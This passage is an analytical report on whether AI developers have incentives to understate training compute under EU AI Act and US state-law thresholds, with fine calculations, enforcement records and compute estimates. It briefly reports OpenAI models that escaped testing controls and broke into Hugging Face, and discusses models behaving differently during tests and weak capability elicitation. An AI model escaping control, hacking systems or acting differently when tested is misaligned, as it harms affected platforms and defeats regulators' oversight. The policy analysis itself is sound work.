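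The table applies the pay-off condition to two imaginary providers that are slightly over the threshold and report a figure below it. The turnovers, the cost of complying and the chance of detection are assumptions, not estimates from real companies. The table sets the loss with other audiences at zero because the filing is confidential.

| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover (assumed) | €40 million | €50 billion |
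| Cost of complying (assumed) | €4 million | €4 million |
| Chance of detection (assumed) | 20% | 20% |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | €1.5 billion |
| Expected fine, at the maximum | €3 million | €300 million |
| Understating pays if detection is less likely than | 27% | 0.27% |

The small provider gains €1 million on average by understating, while the large one loses €296 million. Even if complying cost the large provider ten times as much, it would gain only if the chance of detection was below 2.7%.

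The small provider's result depends heavily on the assumptions. If it also has to carry out the duties once the Commission catches it, detection costs it €19 million instead of €15 million, and the break-even chance of detection falls to 21%. The Commission can also take a model off the market. If half the provider's sales are in the EU and it loses three months of those sales, that costs another €5 million, and the break-even chance falls to 17%. That is below the assumed 20%, so understating no longer pays.

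But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a small overshoot, because the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to a Mondaq article on the Act's enforcement. Suppose the small provider expects a fine of €3 million, has to comply after getting caught, and loses no sales. Detection then costs it €7 million, and understating pays unless the chance of detection is above 57%. If the law did give small firms the lower of the two maximums, the provider's fine could be at most €1.2 million. That is less than the assumed cost of complying, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

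These averages also leave out the risk of ruin. A €15 million fine is more than a third of the small provider's annual turnover, and its owners may be unwilling to take a one-in-five chance of losing that much to save €4 million. The large provider could survive paying 3% of its turnover, but it has almost nothing to gain by taking the risk.

### What the Commission can find out

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission check what a provider tells it by demanding the same access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including the source code, the weights (the model's parameters) and the computers that run it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers would make it hard for a developer to give the Commission a weaker version of the model or to make the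 model behave differently during tests.

Testing is better at exposing understated capabilities than understated compute. A model's weights show how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on or how much synthetic data the developer discarded. For those figures, the Commission would need training records or a witness.

The Commission could find a witness through the whistleblower tool it launched when enforcement began, which lets people who work with AI providers report suspected breaches confidentially. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. The Commission can also interview a company's staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. But it may take more than one person to notice a false total, because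 an engineer who knows the true compute may not know what figure the company filed, and a lawyer who knows the filed figure may not have seen the logs.

The Commission also has a long time to discover a false figure. It can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, and if the breach is continuous, the five years begin only when it ends. An investigation restarts the five-year period, though the total can't normally exceed ten years. If we assume a 10% chance each year that someone exposes the figure, the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. At that rate, the 20% in the table is roughly the chance of exposure within two years.

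The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has limited staff for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

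The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A false compute figure would be harder to notice than a security incident like this one, since there would be no victim to report it.

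#### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about cyberattacks by their models.

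The Commission can fine a developer up to the Article 101 maximum for ignoring a request for information or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading reply. In the earlier example of four developers that preferred to stay silent, the outcome depended on whether the regulator could act against silence. The Commission can do this once it has asked a developer a question. But it has to know which developers to ask, and it may not send a request to a small developer that never notified it.

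Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models in the systemic-risk class received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. A developer that had kept its model out of the class would presumably have avoided these questions.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and the requests alone don't establish a breach, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or an accusation that a company had understated it. This is only weak evidence that companies were honest about compute, because the AI Office began with other subjects.

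The EU regulator's next priorities may not lead it to examine models near the threshold much more closely. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the view of Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible for reducing danger, but a small provider just over the threshold, which has the most to gain from a false figure, would then get the least attention.

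Large providers that can't plausibly claim to be under 10^25 FLOP have a different reason to be careful about how they describe their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that companies' warnings about their own AI might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't release it. If the Commission acted on that view, a developer could lose sales by describing its model's dangers frankly.

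### Pressure to raise the threshold

A developer can also escape the duties without reporting a false figure if the EU raises the threshold. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Their lobbying suggests that both governments expected the duties to burden companies near the threshold. This is evidence that such companies had a motive to understate their compute, but not that any of them did.

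People without that motive also supported a change, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers. If developers can build more capable models with the same compute, a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to which models are the most advanced.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without sending the whole law back through the legislature. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. By February 2026, it had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

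A higher threshold would change which developers have an incentive to understate their compute, but would not remove the incentive. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the developer that used 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP could report its compute accurately without taking on extra obligations. Companies using about ten times as much compute would have a reason to understate it instead. They would probably have higher turnovers and so face larger fines, which would make a false figure less attractive.

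The Commission could also supplement the compute threshold with capability benchmarks. A developer would then have less to gain from undercounting its compute and more to gain from testing its model poorly. That change seems further off, since the same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

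## Do American state laws create the same incentive?

The United States was the first to put a compute threshold into force. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It also required reports on large computing clusters, but only those within a single data centre. Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers were finding ways to spread training across several sites. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

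Three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York then amended its RAISE Act to match SB 53 more closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes a significant step further by requiring audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

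The three laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law from a database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with companies under common control, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical definitions.

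| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue condition for the strictest duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York |
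| Extra duties of large ones | Safety framework; results of risk assessments | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

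### What the states count

A developer must add up the compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or other material changes. The laws don't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The European Commission would count both, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that its total was 9.8 × 10^25 and that the law didn't apply. The laws also don't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so distillation can keep a strong student model under the American threshold too.

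The laws are also unclear about companies that build on someone else's model. A model's compute total includes the original training run, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to improve a free model, which had itself taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, might therefore claim to be under the threshold even though the model's total was 1.2 × 10^26.

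None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its compute. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would probably release the model without the report that the law requires for every frontier model.

### Why the revenue condition matters

A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a web page with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties cost little, so the start-up would save almost nothing by hiding 2% of its compute. It wouldn't risk much either, since the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

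The costly duties apply only when a developer's revenue passes $500 million, and companies rarely want to report less revenue. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $505 million and could delay $6 million of sales until January. Assuming investors value the company at 20 times its revenue, reporting $6 million less could lower its valuation by $120 million, far more than a safety framework is likely to cost. The delayed sales would also count towards the next year's revenue, so a growing company would escape the duties for only a year. Auditors routinely check revenue, and a false figure could amount to fraud against investors. Unlike the shareholders of the manufacturers that Jones studied, a developer's investors have no reason to welcome a low figure.

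New York's original test would have left more room for understatement. It applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer can present low figures for both as signs of efficiency. The two conditions also overlapped heavily. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a 10^26 run would cost $70 million to $100 million. The amended law uses California's revenue test to identify large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

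A developer must meet both the revenue condition and the compute threshold to count as large, so compute alone still decides whether a company with high revenue and a model close to 10^26 FLOP counts as large. For example, a bank or carmaker that earns $5 billion a year and has trained one large model would have all the duties of a leading AI developer if the model took 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, but none if it took 9.9 × 10^25. The company couldn't avoid these duties by putting the model in a small subsidiary, because the revenue of the whole group counts.

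If this company hid its overshoot for a year, it would fail to publish a framework and a report on the model, and might also miss four quarterly summaries of its risk assessments. If a court treated these as six separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other five). If complying cost $4 million, as in the EU example, understating would save money on average under California's law alone if the chance of detection was below 67%. With both states' penalties, the break-even chance falls to 18%. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size would be $150 million. Before the amendment, New York's penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, so the same six violations could have cost $160 million.

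Leading AI developers are so far above both limits that hiding a little compute wouldn't exempt them from the laws. They still have some reason to keep a particular model under 10^26 FLOP, since the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model. A developer could train a powerful teacher model, release only a student model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and publish no report on the student. But the teacher would still be a frontier model, and the developer's framework would have to cover the risks of using it internally.

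### False statements, whistleblowers and audits

All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework.

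A developer that knows its model can help build a biological weapon and says that it can't would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a false compute figure would. An attorney general could argue that the figure misleads people about catastrophic risk, because the laws use compute to identify the models that might pose it, but the developer could reply that it had said nothing about risk. A developer could also break the rule by exaggerating, for example by inventing a catastrophic danger to make its model sound impressive.

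The laws exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were "reasonable under the circumstances". This protects honest mistakes but also makes weak testing hard to punish. A developer that gives its model only one attempt at each hacking task may sincerely believe the low score and report that the model poses little danger. A court would have to decide whether one attempt was a reasonable test, and the laws don't say how much elicitation is enough. An email showing that engineers expected a much higher score over ten attempts would greatly strengthen the state's case.

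Employees could supply such an email. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who counts FLOP may not qualify, though general whistleblower laws still apply. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's act contains no whistleblower protection of its own.

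Whistleblowers may find it easier to spot a developer hiding that it exceeded the compute threshold under these laws than in the EU, where the reported figure is confidential. In California, an engineer who knows that total compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP can check the company's website for the required report.

Rivals will also have a reason to look for large developers that haven't registered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers and divide the cost of running the scheme among them, so each could pay less if a missing rival joined the list. The penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fees.

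Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

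The audit makes it riskier for a registered developer to misreport its test results, because someone outside the company will compare the published summary with the original records. It is less useful against a developer that hides its compute, because a company that claims to be under 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to hire an auditor. The auditor also doesn't have to retest the model. If a developer's framework allows weak tests, an auditor could find that the company had fully followed it.

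### Enforcement so far

Weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

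California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control when it had missed signs that they had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has been transparent about the incident and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. No court has tested the allegations in that report, which concern safeguards and honesty about them, not training compute.

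The case could still affect how developers describe capabilities. Bonta's argument relies partly on the claim that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", a phrase the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes from his office. If that argument succeeds, other developers may worry that a frank internal report on a model's hacking ability will be used as evidence against them, which would give them a reason to test less or write less down. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for missing warning signs, so a developer couldn't count on ignorance as a defence.

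The suit also shows that a state may get information slowly. SB 53 doesn't give California inspection powers like the European Commission's. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his complaint accuses the company of providing little more than public information and redacted documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A state that wanted a developer's training logs might meet the same resistance.

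Congress could change these incentives by passing a law that overrides the states. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. If a federal law put costly duties on developers above a compute threshold, with no revenue condition, start-ups just over the threshold would have a stronger reason to understate their compute.

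California may also revise its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company, which is much easier with revenue than with compute.

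## Have developers understated their compute?

In July 2024, after EU lawmakers had passed the AI Act, Meta reported in its Llama 3.1 paper that training the largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company trying to avoid that classification would hardly have published this figure. But Meta also released the model's weights and disclosed how much text it had used for training, so a much lower figure would have been easy to catch.

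Most leading developers now do not publish their training compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, IEEE Spectrum reported, it said it was withholding the model's training compute, hardware, size and training method. It cited competition and safety. No law had a compute threshold at the time, since President Biden's order came seven months later, so OpenAI must have started withholding the figure for some reason other than avoiding a threshold.

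### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. On the nine questions about compute, the companies averaged 26%. IBM and Writer, a company that makes AI for businesses, earned all nine points each, which was more than half of the total for all 13 companies. They were also the only companies to state the compute used for the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned no points. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one, for naming whoever supplied the computers.

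The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions, made several others stricter and changed the set of companies. But some companies clearly did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Meta didn't release a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicised the index.

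The companies thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it. The two companies that disclosed everything, IBM and Writer, were almost certainly below the EU's threshold. IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million, and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. A model at the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

One would expect that pattern whether developers stayed silent to avoid regulation or to protect trade secrets, since those with the largest training runs have the most to protect. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute keep quiet because they see it as a competitive advantage. AI21's case fits this explanation better than fear of the threshold, since its 2024 figure was only about a seventeenth of 10^25 FLOP.

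Keeping its compute figures from the public also does little to help a developer avoid its duties under EU law, and it is poor evidence of what the developer has told the European Commission in confidence.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Some developers that don't state their compute disclose enough for others to work it out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their models' weights and say how much data they trained on, so anyone can count the parameters and multiply by the amount of data. For companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, researchers usually have to estimate compute from reports about hardware, remarks about cost, or the model's test scores.

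Epoch AI has used benchmark scores for many of its compute estimates. It collects scores for models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

The researchers tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting when estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above it. For DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times too high.

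Errors like these make the method an unreliable way to tell whether a developer has understated its compute. A developer that trains efficiently gets scores that would normally require more compute, so the method overestimates its compute. A developer that reports less compute than the method estimates may therefore have hidden some of it or found a better way to train. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem by fitting the curves only to relatively efficient models. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation before they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

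Remarks about cost aren't much more precise. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI inferred that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range runs from just above the EU's threshold to the American one.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
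| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out. By its count, about two new models a month passed the threshold during 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

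Far fewer models were above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used in American state laws. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4 may have been another, but Epoch AI calls its estimate for that model speculative and thinks the training compute could be as low as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continued, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

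Counts at this level depend heavily on what companies disclose. Epoch AI could estimate Grok-3's training compute fairly precisely because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, had talked about the hardware. If a rival trained an equally large model without sharing such details, the database might list it with a much vaguer estimate, or with none. The counts also leave out any model that a developer has never revealed, such as a teacher model it keeps for its own use.

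Epoch AI's record of the largest training run may show the effect of this silence. In its September 2026 summary of findings, the largest known run was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the same summary, compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Perhaps no developer had trained a model that large, but one or more could have done so without releasing enough information for an estimate.

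### Do models gather just below the threshold?

If developers were limiting their training compute or understating it to avoid the EU's duties, one might expect a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees. Epoch AI's list can't show whether there is one, because it includes only models believed to have reached the threshold. It does show a cluster just above the threshold, with six models estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

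One of the six is Inflection-2, whose developer announced a figure of 1.0 × 10^25 in November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. The match is probably a coincidence, partly due to rounding. The developer said Inflection-2's successor, Inflection-2.5, had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of tests, so the researchers assumed it had used at least as much compute and raised the estimate to 1.0 × 10^25, which put it on the list.

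Some models' reported training compute fell just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Meta's figure for Movie Gen, a video generator, was slightly under it. But Meta had published a much higher figure for Llama 3.1 a few months earlier, so it wasn't trying to keep all its models under the threshold.

Most of the estimates are too imprecise to reveal bunching just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even if it exists. Suppose 20 developers all finished at exactly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI had to estimate each total from benchmark scores. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, only about one of the 20 estimates would fall between 9 and 10 × 10^24. Nearly half would be above the threshold, and a chart of the estimates would show a broad hump.

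Figures calculated from published parameters and training data are precise enough to show a spike, but only a minority of developers publish both. Those that do may have the least to hide. The list also ends in June 2025, two months before the EU's duties began to apply and more than a year before the Commission could impose fines. Most of these developers therefore had a weaker reason to stay under the threshold than they would today.

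Comparing forecasts with later counts wouldn't help much either. Kumar and Manning point out that regulation could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive, which would make their forecast too high. But their range for 2028 is about 200 models wide, so dozens of developers could hold back without pushing the count outside it.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

A fall in one developer's training compute can look suspicious when the industry's trend is steeply upwards. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, but published no compute figure for either. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less, and gave a technical explanation.

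GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run, in which a model learns to predict text. By the time OpenAI was working on GPT-5, developers had found that they could improve a model more cheaply through further training on reasoning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. OpenAI could get better results by giving a smaller model much more of this later training. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experimentation than competition allowed.

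In a hypothetical example, a developer might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train one model and add 1% for later training. For the next model, it might use 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and add 20%, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25. The second model could easily be better despite using about 40% less compute in total, because it uses ten times as much for the kind of training that was improving models the most per FLOP.

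The EU's threshold doesn't explain the fall, because a model as strong as GPT-5 was very likely above 10^25 FLOP anyway. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had more computing power and more experience with the new methods. The explanation is an inference by outsiders, since only OpenAI knows the totals. But it shows that a regulator shouldn't assume a developer has left something out just because it reports less compute for a better model.

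### Export controls and DeepSeek-V3

US export controls give Chinese developers a reason to understate their hardware that is separate from compute thresholds. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese company that admitted to owning restricted chips could expose its suppliers to prosecution, lose access to other American technology and give Washington a reason to tighten the rules. The incentive is to hide which chips a company has and how it got them, which it could do while reporting its training compute accurately.

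The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and stated in a technical report that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first round of US export controls. It calculates as fast as the restricted H100 in the number formats used for training but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

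DeepSeek's figures can be checked in the way that Erben and colleagues recommend, by comparing the estimate from the model with the one from the hardware. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that most developers use:

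2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips would therefore have had to run at about a third of their peak speed. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at 30% to 50%, so the two estimates agree. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in an 8-bit format, for which the peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak the share is only about 17%. That is on the low side, but it gives no reason to think that the company left out chip-hours, because counting any missing hours would make the share even lower.

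DeepSeek would have found it fairly hard to fake this agreement by changing one number. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek released the weights. If it had secretly trained on twice as much text, the compute would have doubled, and the chips would have had to run at about two thirds of their 16-bit peak to finish in the reported chip-hours. DeepSeek would probably have needed to falsify the chip-hours as well. The EU's threshold gave it no reason to understate its compute, because 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is only a third of that threshold.

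But the calculation can't show which chips the company used. The restricted H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so the calculation would come out the same for an equal number of H100 hours.

#### What the cost figure covers

DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. Many people took this as the cost of building a leading AI model from scratch. After DeepSeek's next model, R1, became popular in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips.

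The technical report had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Anyone who read that sentence could hardly have been misled on this point, but people who saw only the number in a headline would have underestimated what DeepSeek had spent.

Other companies' accounts show how much this kind of omission can matter. IBM spent $10 million on its model, but only a fifth of that went to the final pre-training run. The rest went to data processing, experiments and later training. If DeepSeek had split its spending the same way, its pre-training run of about $5.3 million would imply a total near $27 million. Writer spent about 80% of its budget on compute for the model and the rest on research, which would put DeepSeek's total at only $7 million. Neither company closely resembles DeepSeek, so these totals illustrate the uncertainty and are not estimates.

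The omission of V3's teacher model, which Casper and colleagues criticised, may matter less than it first seemed. The teacher was a version of R1, and in September 2025 DeepSeek said in *Nature* that training R1 had cost about $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model. If the version that taught V3 cost about the same, including it would add roughly 5% to V3's published figure, though that version may have needed a base model of its own. To settle such questions, Casper and colleagues would require developers to submit itemised accounts and justify everything they leave out.

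Export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to publish a low number, which also let the company boast about its efficiency. Readers can't tell from the figure alone which motive influenced it, or whether the company was simply reporting what it had spent.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to reach 2.788 million chip-hours. The dispute is mostly about what other chips the company owns. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began, and DeepSeek has acknowledged using A100s for early experiments on R1.

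In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of the export controls. He offered no evidence. A week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a similar total, but it believed DeepSeek had access to a mix of H800s, H100s and weaker H20s, all from the same generation of chips. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and was still selling H20s there when SemiAnalysis wrote, so most of the 50,000 chips could have been bought legally.

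DeepSeek's account of V3 and SemiAnalysis's estimate could both be right. A cluster of 2,048 chips is about 4% of 50,000, and a developer needs the others to run experiments, train other models and serve customers. So V3's training compute is a poor guide to what the company could train next. If SemiAnalysis is right, anyone who inferred from the V3 report that DeepSeek had only about 2,000 chips would have badly underestimated the company's total, even though nothing in the report was false.

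The American government has made stronger claims. In June 2025, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. According to the report, smugglers had installed them in data centres outside China, then taken them apart and shipped them in. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "farfetched", but said it follows up every tip.

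In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't say how the government knew.

All of these people have interests in the matter. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls. Officials who favour those controls would benefit from such evidence. DeepSeek's American rivals look better if its success came from a large stock of restricted chips instead of better engineering.

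Trade statistics make large-scale smuggling more plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 75,000 chips. But customs records don't show who received them, and DeepSeek is only one of many Chinese companies that would want them.

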